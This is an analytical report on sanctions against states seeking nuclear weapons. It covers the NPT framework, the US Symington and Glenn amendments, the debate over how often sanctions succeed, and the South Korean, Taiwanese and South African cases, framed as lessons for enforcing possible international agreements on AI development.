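# Sanctions on states that sought nuclear weapons, and what the outcomes suggest for violators of AI agreements

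## How sanctions against nuclear programmes work and how their success is judged

Nonproliferation sanctions are economic, military or nuclear-supply penalties meant to stop a state from seeking nuclear weapons. Governments have imposed or threatened them many times since the 1970s. South Korea, Taiwan, South Africa, Iraq and Libya gave up their programmes. India, Pakistan and North Korea built arsenals anyway, and Iran continued its programme for long periods under heavy pressure. Writers on sanctions call the state or group that imposes them the sender and the sanctioned state the target.

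The record also bears on international agreements to limit AI development, which researchers have drafted. Any such agreement needs a way to respond to a state that breaks it or lets firms on its territory break it. It is unclear whether sanctions would stop a government that thinks the forbidden capability is vital to its security. Nobody has yet sanctioned a state for breaking such an agreement, so the evidence has to come from the nearest comparable cases. In the nuclear cases, too, governments wanted a capability that they thought would protect them, other governments wanted to deny it to them, and economic pressure was the main instrument short of war.

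### The treaty, the inspectors and the Security Council

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023) sets out what those members promise. Under Article II they may not make or acquire nuclear weapons, receive them from anyone, or seek help in making them. Under Article III they accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The hardest part of a bomb to make is the fissile material, which is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A state obtains it by enriching uranium or by reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from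 spent reactor fuel.

These rules let a government come quite close to a bomb legally. Highsmith notes that enriching uranium to weapons grade does not in itself violate safeguards, provided inspectors can see it. A member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice, and its safeguards agreement then lapses.

*Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*, a chapter of an online course on non-proliferation, describes what happens when inspectors find a violation. The inspectors report to the IAEA's Director General, who informs the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. The Board reports the case to the member states, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It can also impose small penalties by suspending the offender's technical assistance or membership rights. Only the Security Council can bind every state to act. Once it finds a threat to peace, it can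 order sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Its five permanent members, each of which holds a veto, are also the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

Inspectors supply findings, and governments decide what to do about them. In *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, Acton (2009) argued that the regime's main weakness was the difficulty of building a consensus in the Security Council for robust action. He wanted NPT members to agree in advance that the gravest deliberate breaches of safeguards would count as breaches of Article II, the ban on making weapons. That would settle part of the argument before a particular country with allies on the Council was accused.

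### Who can impose sanctions, and with what

A government can act without waiting for the Council by withdrawing things it supplies itself, such as aid, arms, export credit, nuclear fuel and access to its market. A coalition can do the same on a larger scale and add measures that work badly when one country imposes them alone, such as an oil embargo. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a standing coalition of states that export nuclear technology under common guidelines. Its members supply a buyer only if all its nuclear material is under safeguards, with an exception for India. A country that leaves safeguards may therefore lose the fuel for its nuclear power stations.

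Banking has increased what one country can achieve with sanctions on its own. One of the replies to Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, describes how the US Treasury made foreign companies choose between doing business in Iran and keeping access to American financial markets. Many left Iran, so the United States got much of the effect of a coalition without having to persuade other governments to form one.

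The United States also wrote nonproliferation penalties into general law, so that they would apply to any country that crossed a given line. The Symington Amendment of 1976 and the Glenn Amendment of 1977, both named after senators, are the best known. If reliable information shows that a country has crossed the line, the president has to make a formal determination, and the penalties follow unless the law allows a waiver and the president uses it. Highsmith gives the current terms, which Congress has revised since the 1970s:

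| What the country did | What it loses | Can the president waive the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred or received enrichment technology (Symington) | US economic and military aid | Yes, if the cut-off would seriously harm vital US interests and the country has given assurances that it will not build nuclear weapons |
| Transferred or received reprocessing technology (Glenn) | US economic and military aid | Yes, if the cut-off would seriously damage nonproliferation aims or endanger US security |
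| Sought and received bomb designs or components (Glenn) | Aid, arms, government credit, US bank loans to its government, and many technology exports, with exceptions for food and humanitarian aid | Yes, if the penalties would seriously harm vital US interests |
| Tested or received a nuclear device (Glenn) | The same as for bomb designs or components | No; Congress would have to pass a new law |

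A penalty without a waiver is a believable threat because a government considering a nuclear test knows the penalty in advance and knows that the president cannot bargain it away. After the test, however, the president cannot offer relief in exchange for concessions. Allowing waivers weakens the threat, because a target that is useful to the United States for other reasons can expect the president to use them, as Pakistan found.

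### The target's calculation

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the standard work on the subject, treat the target as weighing the costs of defiance against the costs of compliance. In its simplest form the target complies when

S + O > V + R

S is the harm from sanctions that the government would escape by complying. O is whatever else the sender offers, such as aid, trade or a security guarantee. V is the value the government puts on the capability, and R is the risk of giving it up, such as an enemy attacking once the programme is gone. A government complies if it stops, caps or dismantles the programme as demanded, whether or not the sanctions are the reason. It absorbs the sanctions if it bears the harm and continues the programme.

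With invented values of 60 for S, 20 for O, 50 for V and 20 for R, the left side is 80 and the right side is 70, so the target complies.

That result assumes that the target believes the sender. Suppose it sees only a probability *p* that the sanctions will really end, and the offer really arrive, after it has complied. If relief fails to come, it has lost the capability and still suffers the sanctions. The condition becomes

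*p* × (S + O) > V + R

With *p* at 0.8, the left side falls to 64 and the target absorbs the sanctions, even though they are unchanged. In this example the target complies only if it is more than 87.5 per cent sure of relief (70 divided by 80). A sender can try to make up for disbelief with harsher sanctions, but at *p* = 0.5 the harm they do must exceed 120, twice the original figure, for the target to comply.

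This is why assurance, the sender's promise that pressure will end and not return if the target complies, matters as much as the pressure. *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy* (Nooruddin, 2002) summarises work by Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers, who argued that a threat or a promise works only as far as the target expects the sender to stick to its stated policy. They also found that less harmful sanctions can sometimes work better than harsher ones. Distrust probably affects the calculation in two ways, since a government that doubts the sender's promise of relief may also fear what the sender will do to it once it has disarmed, which raises R.

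Each of the other terms has its own difficulty. S depends first on how much the target would lose in trade, aid, finance or protection if the sender withdrew them. It shrinks if a rival of the sender helps the target. The losses also have to fall on the people who decide. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, cites white-ruled Rhodesia, where sanctions lowered the incomes of black Rhodesians while the living standards of whites rose. As for V and R, Hufbauer and colleagues concede that there may be no sanction severe enough when a demand threatens national security or the survival of the regime. V is, in effect, very large for a government that thinks a capability vital.

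The inequality also explains why timing matters. Deterrence uses threats to keep a state from starting something, and compellence uses pressure to make it stop or undo what it has begun. A state that has not started a programme can hold back quietly, and it needs no promise that sanctions will end, because none are in place. Once a programme is under way, the government has to reverse itself in public, give up something it already has, and rely on the sender to keep its promises. Hufbauer and colleagues agree with earlier scholars that compellence is harder. They also cite a 2007 statistical study by Petrescu, which found that sanctions on one party to a military conflict modestly reduced the chance that it, or states in a similar position, would enter new conflicts over the next five years. This finding about wars may not carry over to weapons programmes, but it suggests that sanctions can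 have some effect on other states even when they fail against their target.

### How often sanctions succeed

Until the mid-1980s most scholars thought sanctions were close to useless. The National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) quotes the sociologist Johan Galtung, who judged their probable effectiveness "generally, negative". Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott then assembled the first large dataset, which changed many minds. Their 1990 edition covered 115 cases from 1914 onwards and counted 40 as successes, or about 35 per cent (their table gives 34 per cent because it enters five cases twice). The success rate was similar in the 2007 edition, at 70 of 204 episodes, and in Hufbauer's 2014 update, at a third of 224.

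The meaning of the figure depends on how the researchers score each episode. They give it two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two and count 9 or more as a success. Under these standards, which Hufbauer himself calls "tolerant", an episode can qualify with two marks of 3, meaning that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal the sender only partly reached.

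Pape applied stricter criteria, crediting sanctions with a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the sender had threatened or applied the sanctions before the target changed its behaviour, and no more credible explanation existed for the change. Five of the 40 claimed successes met these criteria. Pape argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, such as the Indian army's four-day conquest of Hyderabad in 1948. In eight cases the target made no real concession, six were commercial disputes, and he left three undecided. Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of under 5 per cent, and Pape thought three of the five were trivial, including Canada's decision not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

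The two nuclear cases on the list show how much the scoring depends on judgment. Hufbauer and colleagues had scored both South Korea and Taiwan as successes. Pape kept South Korea, which had dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, though he called the causes "quite unclear" and said he lacked firm documentation of any alternative. He removed Taiwan because it kept reprocessing after promising to stop. Hufbauer still maintained in 2014 that the mere threat of sanctions had turned both governments away from the bomb.

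Elliott replied to Pape in the same journal, and Pape held his position in a rejoinder titled *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The two sides measure different things. Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, so he had good reason to exclude any case that force might explain. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, and they accept that senders usually combine them with diplomacy, covert action or military threats. Pape's figure is the safer guide for a sender that has ruled out force, but his method discards most of the evidence relevant to a sender that plans to use sanctions as part of a larger package.

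Success rates also vary with the type of goal. In the 2007 edition, sanctions for modest policy changes succeeded in 51 per cent of episodes, and sanctions meant to impair a country's military potential succeeded in 31 per cent. The 1990 edition gave nuclear nonproliferation as an example of a modest goal, but the 2007 edition puts sanctions on states that seek nuclear weapons in the military category. The later classification seems right for a government that believes its survival is at stake, and it implies the lower success rate.

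Researchers also disagree about whether greater economic losses make a target more likely to concede. Pape found no statistically significant link between the two, and pointed to Iraq, which had lost 48 per cent of its national product for more than five years without giving in. Hufbauer and colleagues, who used more cases and scored success more loosely, found that the cost to the target was among the more reliable predictors of success. Part of the difficulty is that S in the target's calculation includes losses it fears, which trade statistics don't record. The recorded loss was nil for South Korea and 0.1 per cent of national product for Taiwan, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out.

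Other patterns in the dataset are less disputed, though they rest on the tolerant scoring. Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of episodes where sender and target had been on cordial terms, and in 18 per cent where they had been antagonists. They succeeded more often against democracies (47 per cent) than against autocracies (27 per cent). The United States acting alone succeeded in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970, but in only 11 of 54 from 1970 to 2014. Acting with partners does not reliably help. According to Nooruddin, Daniel Drezner found that senders tend to seek allies when the target is already a tough one, and that coalitions then lose members. Bapat and several co-authors write that the field has largely moved from asking whether sanctions work to asking under what conditions they do. Some scholars stress the size of the cost, and others stress who bears it.

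A low success rate does not by itself show that sanctions are a mistake. Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, points out that a government has to compare them with its other options, including the losses each would involve. A measure that works one time in five may still be the best choice if the alternatives are war or doing nothing. Success rates also leave out governments that never started a weapons programme because they expected sanctions, and this selection effect can make sanctions look less effective at deterring states than they were.

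## South Korea and Taiwan, and the states that never started

South Korea and Taiwan both began secret work towards a bomb while relying on the United States for their defence. Washington made both stop, mostly with threats it never had to carry out. Few governments that depended so heavily on the United States have started a programme since, which affects how to interpret the low success rate of sanctions against states that did start one.

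### South Korea's French reprocessing plant

President Park Chung-hee feared that American troops were leaving. In 1969 President Nixon told Asian allies to provide most of the troops for their own defence, and by 1971 he had withdrawn one of the two American divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 soldiers. Park's government began nuclear weapons research and negotiated with a French company for a reprocessing plant. In June 1975 Park told American journalists that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if the United States withdrew its nuclear protection.

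By then Washington was watching civilian nuclear sales more closely, because India had used a research reactor from Canada to make the plutonium for its test of May 1974. American diplomats pressed Seoul to cancel the French purchase, and the South Koreans at first refused. The United States then threatened to withhold government-backed loans for South Korea's second power reactor. Towards the end of 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned that the plant would put the alliance at risk. This threat was far more serious, since about 40,000 American troops were helping to defend South Korea against the North. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, also objected to the plant. Park gave up the plant in January 1976.

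South Korea had ratified the NPT in April 1975, so IAEA inspectors could account for the fuel in its reactors. Without the French plant, it had no practical way to extract plutonium in quantity. Research on weapon design was harder to check. A declassified 1978 CIA study dates Park's suspension of the weapons programme to December 1976, almost a year after he dropped the plant. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium in 2000 without declaring either experiment. Both experiments involved tiny amounts, far too small for a bomb.

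It is unclear how much Park wanted the bomb itself and how much he wanted to keep the troops. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017), a doctoral thesis on US alliances in East Asia, argues that allies can win concessions from Washington by playing on its fear of proliferation, and Park's remark to the journalists fits that description. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* compares the South Korean case with American efforts in the same decade over Iran, Pakistan and West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil, and concludes that optimism about America's ability to dissuade was misplaced. The troops probably made the difference in South Korea, since the other governments that wanted the technology, those of Iran, Pakistan and Brazil, had no American garrison to lose.

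### Taiwan, stopped twice

Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, decided he needed nuclear weapons after China tested one in October 1964. According to Global Security Review's *Taiwan's Nuclear What-If*, he ordered the creation of a military research institute in 1966 and made nuclear weapons one of its main tasks. Taiwan signed the NPT in 1968, but its diplomatic position soon worsened when it lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971 and Nixon visited Beijing the next year. McKerracher, in a student research report on US nuclear policy, describes fear of abandonment as a basic reason for the programme. Taiwan also had a Canadian research reactor of the kind India used for its test.

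Declassified American documents cited in Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) show that American concern about Taiwan's nuclear intentions lasted for years. In November 1972 US intelligence agencies produced a secret estimate of Taiwan's nuclear capabilities and intentions. A year later the American embassy reported that Taiwan's foreign minister had reaffirmed a decision not to acquire a reprocessing plant. In September 1976 the State Department was again sending the embassy secret cables about Taiwan's nuclear intentions, because American officials now suspected that Taiwan was building its own reprocessing equipment.

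Taiwan was building nuclear power stations that needed American reactors and fuel, and the United States was its main arms supplier and only important military ally. American officials warned that reprocessing would endanger this cooperation. Chiang's son and successor, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised in September 1976 that Taiwan would not reprocess. The United States still sent a team of nuclear specialists to inspect the laboratories. In 1977 it demanded that Taiwan end its reprocessing work, shut down the research reactor for a time and allow further American visits. Taiwan agreed.

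The settlement left Taiwan with its scientists and a reactor it could restart, and it did nothing to reduce the fear behind the programme. The United States moved diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979 and let the defence treaty with Taiwan lapse a year later. In the 1980s Taiwan resumed secret work on reprocessing. The Americans learned of it from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist at the nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, who left for the United States in January 1988. Global Security Review credits him with abruptly ending the programme.

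This time the United States insisted on steps that Taiwan could not easily reverse. Taiwan permanently shut the research reactor, gave up the heavy water the reactor needed and dismantled the plant for separating plutonium. The United States therefore relied less on Taiwan's word than it had in 1977.

Civilian nuclear power made both governments easier to pressure, although many people have feared that it brings a country closer to the bomb. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that it has two political effects that work against proliferation. An energy programme involves foreign purchases, visible sites and safeguards, which help outsiders detect a weapons programme beside it. It also gives the government more to lose from sanctions. Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear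 weapons. Among countries that did seek them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

### The states that leave no record

Suppose that 20 governments are tempted to build nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend heavily on the state that would sanction them, expect sanctions and never start. The other five go ahead because they have little to lose or want the weapons too much to be deterred. All five are sanctioned, and one gives up. The sanctions record would show one success in five attempts, or 20 per cent, even though 16 of the 20 governments have no programme. The record leaves out the 15 that never started because they were never sanctioned.

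Because of this selection effect, the success rate of imposed sanctions is a poor measure of how well the policy works as a whole, just as a list of speeding fines doesn't show how many drivers keep to the limit. But sanctions shouldn't get credit for all 15, since some of those governments might have held back anyway because a bomb was too expensive or they already felt safe. If ten of the 15 would have held back anyway, then only ten governments would have had programmes without sanctions. Sanctions deterred five of these and stopped one, a success rate of 60 per cent. The true figure depends on what the 15 would have done without sanctions, which nobody can observe directly.

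Sanctions theorists have a more exact version, in which some governments bluff. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) describes a model that Morgan and Miers developed in 1999. The sender threatens sanctions, and the target either gives in or holds out. If it holds out, the sender must impose the sanctions or back down. A weak target will comply once sanctions begin, while a tough one will endure them. The sender cannot tell which kind it faces, so a weak target sometimes holds out, hoping to pass for a tough one.

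Say that winning is worth 100 to the sender. Imposing sanctions costs it 10 if the target soon complies and 20 if the target never does. If *w* is the share of weak targets among those that hold out, the average gain from imposing sanctions is

*w* × (100 − 10) − (1 − *w*) × 20

Backing down gains the sender nothing. If the expression were above zero, the sender would always impose sanctions, and weak targets would stop bluffing. Every weak target would bluff if it were below zero, because the sender would never impose them. The equilibrium is therefore where the expression equals zero. This happens when *w* is 2/11, so imposed sanctions succeed only about 18 per cent of the time. With 15 weak targets and five tough ones, about one weak target bluffs and the other 14 give in to the threat.

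When Morgan and Kobayashi tested the model against a large dataset of sanctions threats and impositions, they found little sign that governments behave this way. For example, the model predicts that threats succeed more often when the sanctions would cost the sender little. It also predicts that senders will be less willing to impose sanctions that would hurt the target badly, because a target that defies such a threat is probably tough. The data supported neither prediction. Morgan and Kobayashi still accept that sanctions often work at the threat stage, but think something other than close mutual calculation may explain it. Their data cover disputes of every kind, and the argument about nuclear programmes requires much less calculation, because a government only has to realise that it could lose American support by starting a programme.

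### Miller's test

To find out whether sanctions had deterred anyone, Miller had to include countries that never had a programme. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* uses a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a separate dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. His 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, extends the work with case studies of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discussed the book in a published roundtable, and Miller replied.

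Miller argues that a threat of sanctions deters a government only if the government depends on the United States and believes the threat. He measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. Before the mid-1970s, governments had little reason to believe such threats, since the United States had seldom punished anyone for seeking the bomb. CNAS (2019), a Washington research institute, also identifies the lack of a sustained record of such sanctions as the early problem. The laws that Congress passed after India's test, including the Symington and Glenn amendments, began to change that. Miller therefore compares the years up to 1976 with the years after.

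If dependence on the United States reduces the chance of a weapons programme much more after 1976 than before, the likelier explanation is something that changed in the mid-1970s. American protection may also make dependent countries less interested in the bomb, but that protection existed in 1965 as well as in 1985.

Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) reports that once the sanctions policies were in place, countries that relied on American support became less likely to seek the bomb, and that this deterrent effect largely explains the worldwide decline in new programmes. The finding holds when he controls for NPT ratification, which also lowers the chance of a programme. A Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. Miller says that no country firmly aligned with the United States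 has started one since the late 1970s. With so few cases, reclassifying a few countries could noticeably change the estimates, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

### Three successes in 22 attempts

Sanctions imposed once a programme was under way succeeded in three of the 22 episodes in Miller's book, or about 14 per cent. The failures include sanctions on South Africa from 1975 to 1982, on Pakistan in 1977–78 and on North Korea from 2002.

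It is unclear from the roundtable which three succeeded. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, says that sanctions worked against South Korea and Taiwan, and that Iraq and, at least temporarily, Iran also backed down, which makes four countries. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, lists Iran and Iraq among the failures of American policy. They differ partly because Macdonald is explaining why the United States achieved little by acting alone, while Fuhrmann is describing what happened after many countries joined in. Miller also counts episodes rather than countries, so Taiwan could appear more than once. South Korea and Taiwan are most likely two of the three successes, and the third is uncertain. This matters little to the overall result, because even four successes would be only 18 per cent.

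Miller argues that imposed sanctions can work because governments sometimes misjudge the consequences of starting a nuclear programme. A government that foresaw the consequences should start only if it had decided that it could bear them, so sanctions would be unlikely to make it stop. Miller describes two situations in which governments misjudge the consequences.

In one, the government did not expect sanctions. Suppose that it values a programme at 70 and that sanctions would do harm worth 100. If it sees only an even chance of sanctions, the expected harm is 50 and it goes ahead. Once the sender shows that it is serious, the expected harm rises to 100 and the programme is no longer worth having. Miller places South Korea and Taiwan here, because both started before Congress had passed the sanctions laws. An explicit warning from its protector was enough to make South Korea give up the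 French plant, some months before the Symington Amendment became law.

In the other situation, the government expects sanctions but underestimates how much they will hurt. It may prepare for American sanctions that do 40 units of harm, then face sanctions from a broad coalition that do 100. Fuhrmann explains Iraq's and Iran's concessions this way.

Both kinds of mistake should become rarer as governments learn from earlier cases. By the 1980s, a government that depended on Washington had good reason to expect punishment. Most of the states that went ahead anyway had little left that the United States could withdraw. Highsmith noted in 2023 that the United States had not had to sanction a partner government for seeking nuclear weapons since the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998.

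### Whether sanctions deserve the credit

Several other changes in the 1970s could explain why fewer countries sought the bomb. Fuhrmann points to the NPT, which came into force in 1970. Miller's statistics account for whether each country joined, but the treaty may also have changed what governments expected of one another, including those outside it. If so, the difference between the years before and after 1976 would partly reflect the treaty. Adding a second dividing line at 1970 would not do much to separate out the treaty's effect, because the years after 1970 and the years after 1976 overlap almost completely.

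Miller replies that the treaty had little effect before the sanctions laws. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. Most of the countries that worried Washington, among them West Germany, Japan, Brazil and Argentina, did not ratify at first. He adds that if the treaty grew stronger later, that was partly because the United States pressed countries to join. This is fairly good evidence that the treaty was not enough by itself, but sanctions might not have worked without it, because it gave the United States a rule to enforce and made it easier for other governments to help. Miller himself says the treaty's effect is hard to determine.

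Macdonald raises the same difficulty about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members began to restrict nuclear exports in the mid-1970s. A country might have stayed away from the bomb because it could no longer buy the equipment. Miller has a stronger answer here. Export controls should have held back countries regardless of their relations with Washington, especially since the Soviet Union also belonged to the group, yet new programmes stopped only among America's partners. Macdonald also notes that by some accounts the group had little effect before the 1990s, which further weakens the export-control explanation.

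Her other criticism, that Miller usually infers what a government believed from what it did, is harder to answer. If Taiwan continued its programme, he concludes that it doubted the American threat. But Taiwan may have believed the threat and continued anyway, because it expected the Americans to abandon it regardless or because it thought it could keep the work secret. Its return to reprocessing after the United States switched recognition to Beijing is consistent with either motive. Miller agrees that more evidence from inside the target governments would have improved his book, and blames language barriers and the shortage of declassified documents. The American archives document Washington's threats in much more detail than Seoul's and Taipei's reasons for giving way.

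Andrew Coe, who also reviewed the book, thinks it neglects the Soviet Union. In his view, each superpower restrained its own allies because it expected the other to do the same. If the United States had let South Korea build a bomb, Moscow might have helped North Korea get one. A committee that advised President Johnson on proliferation in the 1960s concluded that American efforts could succeed only with Soviet cooperation. If Coe is right, American pressure on allies worked partly because the Soviet Union was restraining its own, and similar pressure might not work when the great powers do not cooperate.

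Jayita Sarkar doubts that the United States had a consistent policy. The Carter administration let fuel shipments to India continue after a 1978 law had tightened the rules. Washington kept quiet in 1979 about a suspected South African nuclear test, and it overlooked Pakistan's programme when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Sarkar also argues that threats against allies carried less weight in the 1970s because American economic power was declining, and that European companies kept selling sensitive technology over American objections.

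Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but argues that it was far stricter after 1964 than before. Until then the United States rarely threatened sanctions and even considered helping France with its nuclear weapons. Afterwards it threatened its own allies, and it stopped the programmes in South Korea and Taiwan during the decade in which Sarkar sees American power declining. European countries exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt before 1980, and Miller finds no clear case of a European government doing so since.

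Miller's main finding can still hold despite the exemptions, since a threat can deter many governments even if the sender sometimes fails to carry it out. But the exemptions suggest that it also matters how much the sender needs the target, which his measure of dependence, based on trade, aid and troops, leaves out. The United States needed Pakistan. South Korea and Taiwan were useful allies too, but in the mid-1970s neither could offer Washington anything urgent enough to make it overlook a nuclear weapons program.

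## South Africa, which built six bombs and dismantled them

South Africa had no American troops or defence treaty to lose. Its white minority government built six nuclear weapons under sanctions, then dismantled them all in 1990 and 1991. No other country has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It is hard to tell what sanctions contributed, because most of them were a response to apartheid, the system of racial segregation and white rule. The government began to abolish apartheid at the same time as it dismantled the weapons.

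### From enrichment to an arsenal

South Africa mined uranium on a large scale and sold it to the United States and Britain. The United States supplied a research reactor, Safari-1, and trained South African scientists. By 1967 those scientists had enriched uranium in the laboratory. The government then built a pilot enrichment plant, the Y-plant, outside Pretoria. The plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978, according to *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 1993).

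Work on explosives had begun earlier. In 1971 the minister of mines approved research into nuclear explosions for mining, and in 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster approved the development of a device and a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Accounts differ on when the aim became military. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a book chapter on foreign pressure against the programme, dates the change to 1974, before the first American nuclear sanctions. *Foreign Affairs* dates it to after August 1977, when those sanctions were already in place.

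In between, the government became much more afraid of attack. Angola and Mozambique, two Portuguese colonies that had shielded South Africa from hostile states to the north, became independent in 1975. South Africa intervened in the Angolan civil war with secret American backing. Congress then ended that backing, and Cuban troops with Soviet weapons joined the other side.

P. W. Botha, the defence minister, became prime minister in 1978 and in July 1979 approved building seven weapons. Technicians finished the first device that year and the first bomb that an aircraft could carry in December 1982. They completed six weapons and part of a seventh. Each needed 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and would have exploded with the force of 10,000 to 18,000 tonnes of TNT.

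The government did not plan to use the bombs in battle. If Soviet-backed forces threatened an invasion, it would first reveal the weapons privately to Western governments. If they did not intervene, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one. Botha expected a test to bring American help, saying, "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running."

Official estimates put the bomb program's total cost at about 750 million rand, with no more than 70 million spent in any year. The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, doubted these figures because the state's atomic energy corporation had received up to 980 million rand a year. Even so, the bomb was cheap enough that sanctions were unlikely to make it unaffordable.

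### Sanctions against the bomb and sanctions against apartheid

*South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995) gives the loss from the fuel disputes. The wider economic estimates come from *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*.

| Date | Measure | Main purpose | Effect or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | US stops supplying fuel for Safari-1 | Nuclear | US keeps South Africa's advance payment until 1981 |
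| November 1977 | UN Security Council imposes a binding arms embargo | Apartheid, though it also bars help with nuclear weapons | South Africa expands its own arms industry |
| 1978 | New US law blocks fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station | Nuclear | Loss of 57 million rand (about $30 million) on uranium, plus the cost of new fuel plants |
| 1985 | Foreign banks call in loans | Reaction to apartheid and the unrest it caused | Part of the $15–27 billion cost of financial sanctions |
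| 1986, in force January 1987 | Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act restricts US trade and finance | Apartheid, with a ban on nuclear trade until South Africa joins the NPT | Further economic isolation |

The lower estimate of the loss from financial sanctions is 500 times the loss on the uranium. From 1975 to 1991 the economy grew by about 1.6 per cent a year while the population grew by 3 per cent, so the average South African became poorer. Sanctions were only one cause, since the government was also fighting in Angola and suppressing unrest at home.

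Nuclear concessions therefore could not end the measures that hurt South Africa most. Congress set five conditions for relief under the 1986 act, none of which concerned nuclear weapons: releasing political prisoners, ending the state of emergency, legalizing opposition parties, repealing two racial laws, and negotiating on democracy. In 1986, an American ambassador told Pik Botha, the foreign minister, that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform. The CIA (1988) likewise judged that joining the NPT would not assure South Africa of the usual benefits, such as technical cooperation.

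*I at Least Want to Be Guilty* argues that nuclear pressure failed mainly because leaders who expected the same punishment either way had no reason to give in. The argument fits what those leaders said, but they also had other reasons to refuse. In the early 1980s, a government committee had decided to drag out talks with the IAEA and derail them if it could. Full inspections would have exposed the weapons and the foreign purchases behind the enrichment programme. Complaints about apartheid sanctions were therefore partly an excuse. Even a clear offer to lift nuclear penalties might well have failed while the war in Angola continued.

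### Did early pressure harden the decision to build?

In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that its satellites had found the Kalahari test site. South Africa was preparing a "cold test", a test of the device without its highly enriched uranium. The American ambassador warned of the most serious consequences for relations if South Africa tested a device or took further steps towards a bomb. France threatened to withhold fuel for Koeberg. Vorster cancelled the test, and the government promised that it would neither test nor develop nuclear explosives.

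Pressure stopped the test, which satellites could see, but South Africa kept working on the weapons in secret. Andre Buys, who later led work on nuclear strategy at Armscor, the state arms company, described the mood: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." Waldo Stumpf, another senior nuclear official, recalled that the government concluded joining the NPT would not win it acceptance without political reform at home.

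Both men were explaining the bomb after the fact and had some reason to blame foreigners, so a cable from the time gives firmer support. At the end of August 1977, South Africa's embassy in Washington reported that American policy against white rule had gained momentum that would be hard to stop, even if President Carter changed his mind.

Pressure nevertheless did not start the programme. Vorster had approved the device and the test site before the first fuel cut-off, and P. W. Botha asked for guidelines on producing weapons in July 1977, a month before the confrontation. The pressure may have changed the programme's goal. Buys recalled that after the crisis he asked Botha whether it would be enough to show that South Africa could make a bomb, and Botha told him firmly that the aim was weapons.

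The fuel cut-off more clearly pushed South Africa to make its own fuel. The 1978 American law required a buyer to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards, and the United States applied it to a Koeberg contract signed four years earlier. South Africa responded by building a second enrichment plant and a fuel factory, and meanwhile bought enriched uranium through brokers in Europe. The new plants made little commercial sense. According to a review of a memoir by the nuclear scientist Nic von Wielligh, published on the website of the memoir's publisher, Litera, South Africa abandoned them in the 1990s, when it could again buy from cheaper suppliers.

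Andrew Young, Carter's ambassador to the United Nations, warned in 1977 that ending all nuclear cooperation would end any chance of influencing South Africa. Taiwan, which gave in that same year, still had American reactors and fuel to lose. Miller is therefore right to count the sanctions of 1975 to 1982 as a failure, and they probably also left the United States with less cooperation it could threaten to withdraw later.

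### Dismantlement and inspection

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. He quickly convened an expert committee on the weapons and in November ordered an end to the programme, according to *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (Van Wyk and Möser, 2019), an account based on archives and interviews. The Y-plant closed on 1 February 1990. The next day de Klerk announced that he would legalise the ANC and release Nelson Mandela.

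Technicians began dismantling the bombs in July 1990. They melted down the uranium and destroyed the drawings, while an auditor who answered directly to de Klerk checked that the material from every weapon went back to the atomic energy corporation. They had finished by early July 1991, and South Africa joined the NPT on July 10.

De Klerk delayed signing the treaty for political reasons, according to *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid* (MacKinnon, 2025), a review of Möser's book on the case. He feared a backlash from white conservatives and wanted neighbouring states to join too, which he could present as a political win. The United States and the Soviet Union both pressed the neighbours to join.

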